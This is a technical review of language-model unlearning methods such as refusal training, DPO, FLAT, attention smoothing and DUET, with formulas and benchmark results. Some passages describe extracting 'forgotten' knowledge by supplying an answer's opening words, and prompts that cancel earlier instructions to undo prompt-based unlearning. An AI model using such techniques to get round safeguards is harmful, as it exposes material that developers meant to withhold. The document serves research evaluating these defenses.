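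Wang, Liu and colleagues' own method, UUE, also acts on activations, but it needs the original response to calculate its target. For each forget token, it searches for an addition to the activation that would make that response more likely, then uses the exact opposite of the resulting activation as the target. To protect other knowledge, it allows changes only in directions that the activations of retain text hardly use (an approximate null space). UUE needs no refusal response. On WMDP, where there are no answers, the response is presumably the document's own text.

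To use refusal methods on documents, someone ordinarily has to convert the documents into questions, answers and refusals. Zhong and colleagues did this for WMDP the same way they did for the Harry Potter books, starting with questions from a small language model. A query-only method needs only the questions, but writing them still takes a person or model with enough knowledge of the material.

Conversion also makes the forget set much smaller. The Harry Potter books contain about 1,440,000 tokens, and the 100 questions that Zhong and colleagues used for DUET contain 1,319. Whoever writes the questions therefore decides which facts represent the books, and training has to generalise from those facts to the rest of the books.

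Changing the format can help one method and hurt another. The table gives Zhong and colleagues' ROUGE-L scores for Harry Potter from training without retain data.

| Model | Forget questions (lower is better) | Retain questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 32.1 | 84.3 |
| GA on the raw books | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA on question-answer pairs | 0.0 | 75.8 |
| NPO on the raw books | 24.2 | 69.7 |
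| NPO on question-answer pairs | 30.2 | 46.2 |

With question-answer pairs instead of the books, GA no longer destroyed the retained knowledge, but NPO forgot less and did more damage. The pairs are also far shorter than the books, so these differences could be due to the format, the amount of text, or both. Either way, a method's score on "Harry Potter" means little unless the reader knows which version of the forget set was used.

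### Attention smoothing

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) proposes another way to train on forbidden text without anyone having to write a replacement for it. The method, attention smoothing unlearning (ASU), gets the replacement from an impaired version of the model.

Attention is the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. It scores each earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If three tokens score 4, 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. ASU divides the scores by a number τ, the temperature, before the conversion. At τ = 2.3, which Zare Zade and colleagues used for 5% of TOFU, the weights become 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, so the layer takes in more information from less relevant tokens.

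A frozen copy of the model with this flattened attention acts as the teacher. It still writes grammatical sentences but is much worse at recalling facts. Zare Zade and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o sort the tokens of TOFU answers into factual ones, such as names, and function words, such as "the" and "is". As the temperature rose, the loss grew far more sharply on factual tokens than on function words. At very high temperatures the teacher's sentences stop being grammatical too, so a user has to look for a temperature that disrupts factual recall but not grammar. The paper gives a proof that a suitable range exists, but the last step requires factual recall to fail at a lower temperature than grammar does. The stated assumptions don't guarantee this, so the experiments are better evidence for the range than the proof is.

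The model being trained, the student, learns to match the teacher on the forget set:

L_ASU(θ) = average over D_f, and over positions t in y_f, of KL( p_teacher(· | x_f, y_f up to t − 1) ‖ p(· | x_f, y_f up to t − 1; θ) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. An added retain loss protects other knowledge.

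ASU needs the tokens of the forget response, but only as context that both models read before predicting each next token. When the next token in the response is "Historical", the loss compares the student's probabilities for every possible token with the teacher's and gives "Historical" no special role. With a document, the passage itself replaces y_f, so ASU works on novels and news articles as well as on question-answer pairs.

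The response need not come from the original training data either. In a test of unlearning facts about real people, Zare Zade and colleagues didn't know what text the model had been trained on, so they asked it questions about people it had learned a lot about and used its answers as the forget set. The user then doesn't have to find a source text, but the unwanted knowledge is still saved in a file.

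When the data to be forgotten was 10% of TOFU, ASU scored 78.7 out of 100 for forgetting and 73.8 for utility, down from a utility of 75.9 before unlearning. NPO with the same retain loss scored 73.0 for forgetting and 56.6 for utility. This forgetting score combines several measures, such as low overlap with the true answer. Unlike TOFU's forget quality, it does not involve a comparison with the retraining target.

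The MUSE benchmark does allow that comparison. The table shows MUSE scores for ASU with a KL retain loss. "Verbatim" measures how closely the model can continue passages from the forget set, and the other two columns measure its answers to questions.

| Collection and model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
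| News, ASU | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| News, retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 |
| Books, before unlearning | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Books, ASU | 5.3 | 28.6 | 62.5 |
| Books, retrained | 14.4 | 30.3 | 68.7 |

ASU brought the model's factual knowledge of the books close to the retrained model's level. For the news articles, it reduced verbatim recall more than retraining did but left considerably more factual knowledge, so a model can lose the ability to recite an article and still answer questions about it.

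ASU can also damage unrelated skills. In the test on real people, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 75.5% to 68.8% with one retain loss and to 63.9% with another. Refusal training with the second retain loss kept accuracy at 74.5%, but it wiped out knowledge of comparable people that the model should have retained.

Written refusals can still improve ASU when the forget data contains questions. Zare Zade and colleagues combined ASU with a refusal-based method on 10% of TOFU, which raised the forgetting score from 78.7 to 86.9 and utility slightly, to 75.6. They could not use this combination on MUSE or WMDP because the forget documents contain no questions to refuse.

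## Methods that need a refusal response: refusal training, DPO and FLAT

GA, NPO and RMU do not specify what the model should say instead of the forgotten answer. A refusal response does. Refusal training needs only forget inputs and refusal responses, while DPO and FLAT also need forget responses, because they train the model to favour the refusal over the answer.

### Refusal training and SNAP

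Refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of x_f and y_e. When a user asks about Carmen Montenegro's genre, "I do not know the answer." becomes the correct reply, and training makes it more likely:

L_refusal(θ) = −average over D_f of log p(y_e | x_f; θ)

This loss does not use the forget response y_f, so whoever prepares the data needs to know which questions to cover but not their answers. They can use the same one-sentence refusal for every question.

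The version that Zhong and colleagues cite is SNAP. Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *SNAP*, tested it mainly by making chat models forget Peter Parker, the fictional character behind Spider-Man:

1. GPT-4 writes questions about Peter Parker, and a filter drops any that are too similar to the rest.
2. GPT-3.5 writes a reply to each question, saying that it has no access to the information.
3. GPT-4 writes questions about related subjects, such as the rest of the Marvel series, and GPT-3.5 answers them correctly.
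4. The model trains on both sets, with a penalty on how far its weights move from their starting values.

After training, Llama-2-7B refused 94% of test questions about Peter Parker and answered 96% of the related ones, but it also refused about 20% of questions on unrelated subjects. The results for Bill Gates, a real person, were similar. Choi and colleagues also tried instructing models to refuse, without training them, but Llama-2 refused only 22% of the questions and another model, Mistral, refused 8%.

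### Refusing without forgetting

Refusal training makes the true answer less likely, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. But it can do so by changing only how the reply begins. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Carmen" with probability 0.9. After "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of", it gives "Historical" a probability of 0.95. Training makes "I" the likely first word instead. If the probability of "Carmen" drops to 0.009, the whole answer becomes a hundred times less likely, even if the probability of "Historical" stays at 0.95. Refusal training never includes the answer's opening words as input, so the loss does not act directly on the predictions that follow them. Someone who types those words may still get the genre.

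Choi and colleagues concede that SNAP doesn't completely remove the knowledge from the weights. One of their experiments shows that a model can refuse almost every question and still keep almost all the knowledge and skill that benchmarks measure. When they left out the related questions of step 3, the model refused 98% of unrelated questions, but its average score on nine standard benchmarks fell only from 56.0% before unlearning to 55.2%. Most of these benchmarks compare the probabilities of given answers, so the model has no opportunity to refuse.

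The same gap makes refusal rates a poor measure of unlearning. SNAP's score for forgetting is the share of replies that are refusals, which a model can raise by recognising the topic. The model refused 93% of questions that take several steps of reasoning, but Choi and colleagues suggest that it could recognise that Peter Parker was involved without working through the steps.

### Why one wording spreads

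When trained without the related questions, SNAP's model refused them all, along with every question about Peter Parker. The pairs of x_f and y_e contain no example of a question that the model should answer, so making a refusal more likely after every prompt lowers the loss just as well as making it more likely only after prompts about Peter Parker. A fixed wording strengthens this effect because each training example raises the probability of the same few tokens. "I do not know the answer" fits a question about Carmen Montenegro and one about the capital of Australia, while an ordinary answer about Montenegro fits only the first.

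Retain examples help the model learn which prompts to refuse and which to answer, if they are similar enough to the forget set. When Choi and colleagues replaced the Marvel questions in their retain set with general ones written by people, the model answered unrelated questions well but had trouble telling related questions from those it should refuse.

*Unlearning That Lasts* measured how far refusals spread under its method, JensUn, which trains the model towards the fixed reply "No idea". The test used 400 questions close to the forgotten topics, each in ten wordings. The exact phrase "No idea" never appeared, but 4.2% of the replies were other refusals or repeated fragments of a refusal. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. These figures probably understate the spread, because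 unlearning also trained the model to answer the same 400 questions.

Learning to refuse can also carry over to later unlearning requests. When Choi and colleagues removed three Marvel characters one after another, the first took four or five passes through the data and the others only one or two. They suggest that the model had already adapted to this kind of unlearning and needed only small adjustments.

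### DPO: preferring the refusal to the answer

DPO supplies the contrast that refusal training lacks. The refusal takes the place of the preferred response in its loss, and the forget response takes the place of the rejected one:

L_DPO(θ) = −(1/β) × average over D_f of log σ( β log [p(y_e | x_f) / p_ref(y_e | x_f)] − β log [p(y_f | x_f) / p_ref(y_f | x_f)] )

Each example is now a triple (x_f, y_f, y_e), and training also needs the reference model. NPO is this loss without the y_e term.

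The loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.0001 and the answer 0.5. Training could raise the refusal to 0.1 and leave the answer at 0.5, or cut the answer to 0.0005 and leave the refusal unchanged. Both changes multiply the ratio of refusal to answer by 1,000 and produce the same loss, but only the second makes the answer less likely. A user can therefore provide the sensitive answers and still get a model that has mostly learned to refuse.

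This seems to have happened when Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) used DPO to remove two authors, or 1% of TOFU, from Llama-2-7B. They reported the test in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with only Forget Data*, the paper that introduced FLAT. After unlearning, the model still gave the forget answers an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

*Opt-Out* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the SNAP paper, compared refusal training, DPO and NPO on facts about 20 real people. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Forget quality" combines a low probability for the true answer, little overlap with its wording and no preference for it over wrong answers. This differs from TOFU's forget quality, which is a p-value. "Retain quality" combines similar measures for people connected with the 20 and for general questions.

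| Method | Forget quality | Retain quality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.5 | 51.2 | 68.1 |
| Refusal training, no retain data | 84.3 | 3.5 | 61.8 |
| DPO, no retain data | 76.3 | 0.0 | 37.9 |
| NPO, no retain data | 89.7 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| Refusal training with retain data | 71.9 | 46.1 | 63.2 |
| DPO with retain data | 84.9 | 44.9 | 57.9 |
| NPO with retain data | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.5 |

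Without retain data, DPO and NPO nearly halved the model's MMLU score. Refusal training kept most of it, but its retain quality collapsed too. This fits SNAP's pattern of a model that refuses nearly every question but keeps most of its knowledge. With retain data, DPO forgot more than refusal training, which suggests that the forget response contributes to forgetting. But NPO, which uses no refusals, came close to DPO's forgetting score and did less damage to MMLU, so the refusals in DPO added very little on these measures. Refusals can improve the reply a user sees, but none of the three columns measures that. Choi and colleagues' final method in *Opt-Out* drops refusals and uses NPO's loss.

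### How FLAT gets its loss

FLAT uses the same triples as DPO but no reference model. Wang, Wei and colleagues derive its loss from an f-divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q over the same items z, it is:

Div(P ‖ Q) = sum over z of Q(z) × f( P(z) / Q(z) )

Here f is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function with f(1) = 0. It is unrelated to the subscript in x_f. If P and Q are identical, every ratio is 1, so the divergence is 0. Different choices of f give different divergences, including the KL divergence.

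In FLAT, P is the distribution of forget questions paired with refusals, and Q is the distribution of the same questions paired with forget responses. Training should push the two apart. Nobody can list the probability of every possible text, so FLAT uses the variational form, which replaces these probabilities with averages over examples:

1. Define f*(u), the conjugate of f, as the largest value that u × t − f(t) takes for any t.
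2. It follows that f(t) is at least u × t − f*(u), whatever t and u are.
3. Set t to P(z)/Q(z) and u to g(z), where g can be any function that gives each item a score.
4. Multiply both sides by Q(z) and add up over all z.

The result is:

Div(P ‖ Q) ≥ average of g(z) over P − average of f*(g(z)) over Q

The two sides are equal for the best choice of g, written g*. A set of refusals and a set of forget responses are then enough to estimate the divergence.

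However, the model does not appear in this formula, because the questions and both sets of responses are fixed text. FLAT brings the model in by scoring each response with its average token probability:

P̄(y | x; θ) = [ p(y₁ | x) + p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ] / |y|

For one question, the loss is:

L_FLAT(θ) = −g*( P̄(y_e | x_f; θ) ) + f*( g*( P̄(y_f | x_f; θ) ) )

Pang and colleagues give the loss in this form too. Its signs are the reverse of those in the variational formula because training minimises the loss in order to maximise the divergence. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the forget response becomes less likely.

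For the total-variation divergence, f*(u) = u and g*(v) = tanh(v)/2, where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps its output between −1 and 1. The loss becomes:

L_TV(θ) = ½ tanh( P̄(y_f | x_f; θ) ) − ½ tanh( P̄(y_e | x_f; θ) )

Suppose the average token probability is 0.9 for the forget response and 0.2 for the refusal. FLAT's loss is then ½ × 0.716 − ½ × 0.197, or about 0.26. If training lowers the forget response's probability to 0.1 and raises the refusal's to 0.9, the loss falls to ½ × 0.100 − ½ × 0.716, or about −0.31. FLAT's loss can never fall below −0.38, whereas GA's keeps falling without limit as an unlikely answer becomes even less likely.

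Wang, Wei and colleagues tested four divergences. In the table, a is the refusal's average token probability and b is the forget response's.

| Divergence | Loss | a = 0.2, b = 0.9 | a = 0.9, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ tanh(b) − ½ tanh(a) | 0.26 | −0.31 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + e^b) + log(1 + e^−a) − log 4 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Pearson | b + b²/4 − a | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| KL | e^(b − 1) − a | 0.70 | −0.49 |

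These losses are only loosely related to real divergences. In the derivation, the best g depends on how P and Q compare at each item, but FLAT applies one fixed formula to a single average probability. Wang, Wei and colleagues prove that the estimated divergence approaches the true one as the number of examples grows, but their proof allows g to be fitted to the examples, and FLAT never fits g. It is safer to think of FLAT as a bounded contrast between two average probabilities.

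Averaging can also make a refusal look likely when the model would almost never begin it. Suppose a refusal has six tokens and the model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.95. The average is 0.79, which FLAT's loss treats as a likely refusal, but the probability of the whole refusal is 0.01 × 0.95⁵, or less than 0.008. DPO multiplies the token probabilities, so a very unlikely first token makes the result very small.

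### What "only forget data" means

The title of the FLAT paper refers to unlearning without a retain set or a reference model, not to using little forget data. For each question, FLAT needs an answer that states the knowledge to be removed and a refusal. For two TOFU authors, that makes 40 questions, 40 answers and 40 refusals.

Like FLAT, plain GA needs neither retain data nor a reference model. Conference slides by Wang, Wei and colleagues list the rival methods that need one or the other, and GA is on neither list. Unlike GA, FLAT also needs a refusal response, which serves as the training target in place of the answer.

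### FLAT's results

When Llama-2-7B unlearned 1% of TOFU, the total-variation version of FLAT kept model utility at 0.637, compared with 0.635 before unlearning. ROUGE-L recall on the forget questions fell from 0.99 to 0.44, close to the retrained model's 0.41. Forget quality rose from almost zero to 0.054, but DPO and PO, which is refusal training with a retain loss, had the same score. ROUGE-L recall also dropped from 0.98 to 0.88 on questions about the authors the model should have remembered, a loss that the utility score does not reflect.

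FLAT had a smaller advantage with other models. On Phi-1.5, its best forget quality was 0.014, about half of PO's 0.029. On OPT-2.7B, the total-variation version scored 0.007, below the 0.01 threshold that Wang, Wei and colleagues use for successful forgetting.

They also compared FLAT's KL version with DPO without its reference model, using the same TOFU answers and refusals for both. FLAT gave the forget answers a lower average probability (0.76 against 0.81) but reproduced more of their wording (ROUGE-L recall of 0.52 against 0.40). Neither figure suggests that the f-divergence matters much. An average probability of 0.76 per token also means a model given the start of an answer can often continue it.

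Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-2.7B on the first Harry Potter novel and then had it unlearn 400 passages from the series. To test it, they gave it 200 tokens of a passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the book. The score is the difference between this match and that of a model without the fine-tuning, so lower is better.

| Method | Difference from the target model | Perplexity |
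|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.53 | 15.6 |
| PO | 2.16 | 14.9 |
| DPO | 2.22 | 16.8 |
| NPO | 1.26 | 19.7 |
| FLAT, total variation | 1.40 | 15.6 |
| FLAT, KL | 1.32 | 15.5 |

FLAT hardly affected the model's general ability to predict text, but even its KL version closed only about a seventh of the original gap. PO and DPO left the model further from the target than it was before unlearning, probably because a refusal shares almost no words with the novel, whereas a model never trained on the novel would still continue the passage in ordinary prose.

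The MUSE news articles exposed much larger differences between the four versions.

| Model | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| FLAT, total variation | 1.7 | 13.6 | 31.8 |
| FLAT, Jensen–Shannon | 1.9 | 36.2 | 38.5 |
| FLAT, Pearson | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| FLAT, KL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

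The total-variation version removed more than retraining did and kept a little over half of the knowledge it should have kept. The KL version, which Wang, Wei and colleagues recommend as the most consistent of the four, kept none of it. They count the Pearson version's score of 0.2 as a success because it is above zero. MUSE also tests whether an outsider can tell that the forget articles were once in the training data. A retrained model scores 0 on this test, while the FLAT models scored between 27 and 59. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation.

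*RePAIR* (2026) says that FLAT works on batches of examples and cannot remove a single data point. FLAT's loss is defined for one example at a time, so any such limit must come from how training works in practice rather than from the formula.

### Who writes the refusals, and what their wording changes

A refusal doesn't contain the secret, so it is the easiest item to produce. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest writing one by hand or generating it with an open model such as Llama 3.1. Their default is a version of "I don't know", and they took the refusals for Harry Potter from an earlier paper. SNAP uses GPT-3.5 to write a separate refusal for each question. This makes the wording more varied but requires sending the questions to an outside company.

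Small changes to a refusal's wording may not matter. *Unlearning That Lasts* replaced "No idea" with "Don't know that" and again found complete forgetting on its test questions. The kind of response matters more. On TOFU, Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced refusals with ordinary, unrelated answers. With the total-variation version on Llama-2-7B, ROUGE-L recall for the authors the model was meant to remember rose from 0.88 to 0.96, but forget quality fell from 0.054 to 0.007. The higher recall is consistent with a shared refusal spreading to other questions while varied answers do not.

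A more basic problem, whatever the wording, is that someone chooses the refusal rather than estimating what a retrained model would say. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) makes this criticism of FLAT. A model that had never trained on data about Carmen Montenegro might guess a genre when asked about her. A consistent refusal is usually better for the user than a wrong guess, but it moves the model further from the retraining target.

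### Separating removal from refusal

Two papers from 2026 treat removal and refusal as separate tasks. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishable Deletion* that neither is enough alone. Suppressing an answer can leave the model producing nonsense or invented facts. Systems that detect and refuse forbidden questions leave the knowledge in the model, where an attacker may be able to extract it. This criticism is about systems that leave the weights unchanged, but it also applies to refusal training whenever the weights still hold the answer.

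They propose training the model to have no confident answer and adding the refusal afterwards. To measure confidence they use a quantity called energy, computed from the model's logits, which are the raw scores z that it converts into probabilities:

E = −T × log( sum over all tokens v of e^(z_v / T) )

T is a constant. Large logits give a low energy, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the model has an answer ready. Training separates the energies of forget and retain content. When a user asks a question, an energy above a threshold triggers a refusal. Yang and colleagues report average gains over earlier methods of about 25% with Llama models and 33% with Qwen models across TOFU, WMDP and MUSE.

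Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. With T = 1 and three possible tokens, logits of 10, 2 and 1 give an energy of about −10 and a probability above 0.999 for the first token. Subtracting 8 from every logit raises the energy to about −2 but leaves all three probabilities unchanged. Training could in principle raise the energy this way without lowering the probability of the answer, so separate tests are needed to show that the knowledge has been removed.

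In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that takes both images and text can decline an open question after refusal training and still pick the right answer from a list. Their results only modestly support this claim. ASRU, the one refusal-based method in their comparison, lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's scores on both open and multiple-choice questions by roughly a third.

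Their own method, FASD, uses separate losses for the two tasks. To remove knowledge, it applies NPO's loss only to the words that carry it, such as "Jasper Norwood" in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". To teach refusal, it has the model write its own reply and compares the model's probabilities at each token with those of a frozen copy instructed to say the information is unavailable. Before the comparison, FASD deletes the forbidden name from the copy's probabilities, because the copy tends to complete the name if the reply has already begun it. FASD therefore needs forget responses and an instruction, but no written refusals.

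With Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 49.2% to 1.7%, while NPO lowered it only to 48.3%. The 1.7% result conflicts with one of Chen, Wen and colleagues' own criteria, that the correct option should not become the model's last choice. Scholten and colleagues found that NPO leaks information in this way. A model that had lost the information would sometimes pick the correct option by chance, so 1.7% suggests that the model can still identify that option and avoids it. With the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy fell to 5% on the forget set but only from 61% to 40% on a separate test of the same forgetting.

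## DUET: learning from a copy of the model that is told to refuse

Like FASD, DUET uses a frozen copy of the model that is instructed to withhold information, but DUET gets its entire training signal from that copy. It builds on an even easier way to make a model withhold a subject, which is to tell it to.

### Unlearning by instruction

A company that runs a chatbot can put an instruction before every user's message, telling the model to answer as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. Many models will follow it. This method needs a description of the subject but no training data, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

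Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that such prompts could compete with some fine-tuning methods. In their Harry Potter test, they prompted the model to answer "as if you never knew about it" and to keep the unlearning secret. They asked several models 300 questions about the series and used GPT-4 to score each reply from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. The prompt halved Llama-2-7B's score, though 20 steps of an early fine-tuning method lowered it further. The prompt worked better on larger models, and GPT-4 with the prompt scored lower than every Llama-2 model, fine-tuned or not.

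The prompt could also disrupt unrelated tasks. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of everyday reasoning, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, while two other general tests hardly changed. Guessing would give 25%, so the prompt probably interfered with how the model handled the test's format.

Results were weaker for TOFU's obscure authors, where a one-line prompt did not change the replies. In *LEAF-OPD*, Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) did better with their own prompt, which cut Llama-2-7B's ROUGE-L recall on the forget questions from 0.99 to 0.59. But they added it only to forget questions, and a real service would have to recognise those questions flawlessly to do the same. On WMDP, Thaker and colleagues told the model to answer incorrectly if a question could help create a weapon. The prompt lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 48.7%, compared with 31.2% for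 RMU, and lowered MMLU accuracy by 12 points.

An instruction works only while it is in the prompt, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out. In conference slides, Zhong and colleagues describe instructed models as pretending to have unlearned. The instruction also gets longer with every request. One in *Cortex* (2026) lists people from Confucius to Justin Bieber and tells the model to deny knowing them and to leave them out of its other answers. A user who got the model to reveal such a list would learn whom the company wanted forgotten.

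### Training a prompt into the weights

Researchers already had a way to make a prompt's effect permanent. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as the original model behaves with it:

L(θ) = KL( p_ref(X | C) ‖ p(X; θ) )

C is the prompt and X is the text that follows it. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from a different and usually larger teacher. Here the teacher and student start with the same weights, as Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) explain in *Learning by Distilling Context*, and differ only in the prompts they are given. The developer has to supply the two prompts and a set of inputs, but no correct outputs.

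Snell and colleagues tested this on ten language tasks. Their model had an average ROUGE-L score of 43.4 with instructions and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without instructions. The instructed model is generally the upper limit for the student, and this also holds in DUET.

Thaker and colleagues suggested using a prompted model's replies as fine-tuning examples for unlearning. This would be refusal training in which the prompted model writes the refusals. DUET instead copies the scores that the prompted model would use to choose the first word of its refusal.

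### How DUET works

Those scores are the logits z, which the model converts into probabilities as follows:

p_v = e^(z_v) / (sum over all tokens w of e^(z_w))

A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. One DUET training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of forget and retain questions, without their answers.
2. Put the instruction c before each question x, give both to the frozen copy and record its logits for the first token of the reply.
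3. Give the question alone to the copy in training and record its logits for the same position.
4. Find the K tokens to which the frozen copy gives the highest logits. K is 1,000 in the main experiments, out of about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 3.2.
5. For each of these tokens, subtract the frozen copy's logit from the trained copy's and apply the Huber loss to the difference.
6. Add up the results and change the trained copy's weights to lower the total.

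In symbols, the objective is:

L_DUET(θ) = average over questions x in D_f and D_r of [ sum over the top K tokens k of H( z_k(x; θ) − z_k,ref(c, x) ) ]

H is the Huber loss. In its usual form, H(d) is ½d² when d is between −1 and 1, and |d| − ½ otherwise. A difference of 6 therefore produces no larger a gradient on a logit than a difference of 1, which keeps a few extreme scores from dominating the training. Zhong and colleagues match only the highest scores because they regard the remaining tokens as mostly noise.

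Suppose the question is "Which school house does Harry Potter join?" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The scores below are invented, and the resulting probabilities are in brackets.

| First token of the reply | Trained copy at the start (question alone) | Frozen copy (instruction and question) | Difference | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harry" | 9 (72%) | 4 (0.5%) | 5 | 4.5 |
| "Gryffindor" | 8 (26%) | 2 (0.1%) | 6 | 5.5 |
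| "I" | 5 (1.3%) | 9 (73%) | −4 | 3.5 |
| "Unfortunately" | 3 (0.2%) | 8 (27%) | −5 | 4.5 |

The loss starts at 18. Training lowers the first two scores and raises the others. When every score is within 0.5 of its target, the loss is at most 0.5 and the model begins more than 98% of its replies with "I" or "Unfortunately". It then writes the rest of the reply as usual, and a chat model that starts with "Unfortunately" will probably refuse. Nobody has to write that refusal, and the loss covers only the first token of the reply.

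Zhong and colleagues saw this change in Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, its most likely first words in response to a question about Harry Potter came from the books or began an answer. After training, they included "None" and "Unfortunately", and the words from the books were no longer in the top ten.

DUET also tests different values of K. The forget column gives ROUGE-L for 500 questions about Harry Potter, on a scale of 0 to 100. The original model scored 40.0.

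| Scores matched | Forget questions (lower is better) | Retain questions (higher is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| 5,000 | 9.6 | 74.6 | 59.4 |

Matching a single score produced just as much forgetting but lowered utility. The amount of forgetting is surprising, because one token's score does not determine which token is most likely. In the invented example, training could raise "I" to 9 and leave "Harry" at 9, and the model would then start with "I" only 42% of the time. In practice, the answer's scores must have fallen as well.

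The result also weakens Zhong and colleagues' explanation that DUET succeeds because many scores carry more information than one word. When they fine-tuned the model on just the first word of a written refusal, the forget score fell only from 40.0 to 39.0, even though DUET with K = 1 also teaches one word per question. Perhaps it matters that DUET takes this word from the frozen copy's own response, so the model was already likely to produce it.

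The paper gives forget scores of 4.9, 6.0 and 6.1 for what appears to be the same main version of DUET, so differences of about a point mean little here.

### Whether the first word is enough

Zhong and colleagues match only the first token of the frozen copy's refusal because they expect it to determine the rest of the reply. They tested this by matching later tokens too. With three tokens and the same learning rate (the size of each weight update), the forget score was 20.8, far worse than with one. Matching the whole refusal gave 6.1, but MMLU accuracy fell to 55.9%, compared with 61.5% for the usual one-token version.

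Pang and colleagues got a different result on TOFU. In LEAF-OPD, the trained copy writes its own reply, and an instructed frozen copy supplies target probabilities at every token. The full method reduced ROUGE-L recall on the forget questions to 0.003 for both Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. When the researchers trained on only the first token, recall was still 0.92 or 0.45 for Llama-2-7B, depending on the loss, and below 0.3 for Qwen3-8B with either loss.

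The choice of loss may explain part of this disagreement. The two LEAF-OPD losses are the KL divergence taken in opposite directions. KL(trained ‖ frozen), which gave the 0.92, multiplies the push on each token by the token's current probability, so it barely raises an unlikely word such as "Unfortunately". With the invented scores above, its first step would even make "Harry" slightly more likely. KL(frozen ‖ trained), which gave the 0.45, pushes each logit by the difference between the two models' probabilities, which works better for rare words. DUET's Huber loss doesn't use probabilities and pushes all four tokens equally hard. This explanation is only plausible, because the two papers also used different models, subjects and instructions.

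Pang and colleagues also measured how far into an answer an instruction's influence lasts. They took the original model's answers to forget questions and compared each token's probability with and without the instruction. In their example, about an invented author born in Kuwait City, the instruction made the first token much less likely but had little effect on later ones. The model could refuse at the start, but the instruction did little to stop an answer already under way. LEAF-OPD deals with this by first fine-tuning the frozen copy on a few examples about other invented people (20 for TOFU), so that the instruction affects later tokens too.

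DUET has no such step, and its loss is computed only on the first token. It could therefore have the same weakness as refusal training, where someone who supplies the first few words of the answer may get the rest. Zhong and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked the model to continue passages about Harry Potter instead of answering questions. ROUGE-L fell from 26.5 to 7.1, which is encouraging. But the passage was part of the user's message and the model still started its own reply, so the test does not rule out this weakness.

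### What the instruction has to say

The wording of the instruction determines what DUET teaches. Zhong and colleagues trained the model on the same Harry Potter questions with four different instructions. The first two rows are for models without DUET training.

| Model and instruction | 100 forget questions | 500 forget questions | Retain questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no instruction | 32.13 | 39.99 | 84.29 | 61.46 |
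| Original model with the full instruction | 2.18 | 4.52 | 80.09 | 61.46 |
| DUET, full instruction | 4.27 | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 |
| DUET, short instruction not to answer about Harry Potter | 4.98 | 10.14 | 81.98 | 60.71 |
| DUET, "Do not answer any question" | 15.65 | 25.59 | 50.54 | 60.87 |
| DUET, "Shorten your answer" | 28.43 | 27.58 | 83.50 | 61.45 |

An irrelevant instruction caused little forgetting, so the effect does not come simply from training on the questions. Part of the drop from 39.99 to 27.58 in the last row may not be forgetting, since MUSE's version of ROUGE-L also depends on reply length.

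The instruction to refuse everything worsened both retention and forgetting. DUET also puts the instruction before the retain questions, so the frozen copy has to distinguish the questions it covers from those it doesn't. An instruction to refuse everything covers the retain questions too, so it taught the model to withhold answers it should have given. The model also forgot less about Harry Potter, perhaps because the frozen copy often failed to follow an instruction that conflicted with the question right after it.

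The instructed model scored somewhat better overall than the DUET model trained to imitate it, with 61.22 against 55.90. Zhong and colleagues calculate this score by adding the reductions on the two forget sets to the changes in the two utility scores. The instructed model's MMLU score matches the original model's to two decimal places, so Zhong and colleagues may have run that test without the instruction. If so, the comparison leaves out any harm the instruction does to general knowledge, which Thaker and colleagues' results suggest can be considerable.

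Prompts designed to cancel earlier instructions undo most of what an instruction alone achieves, but they have little effect on DUET because it trains the model.

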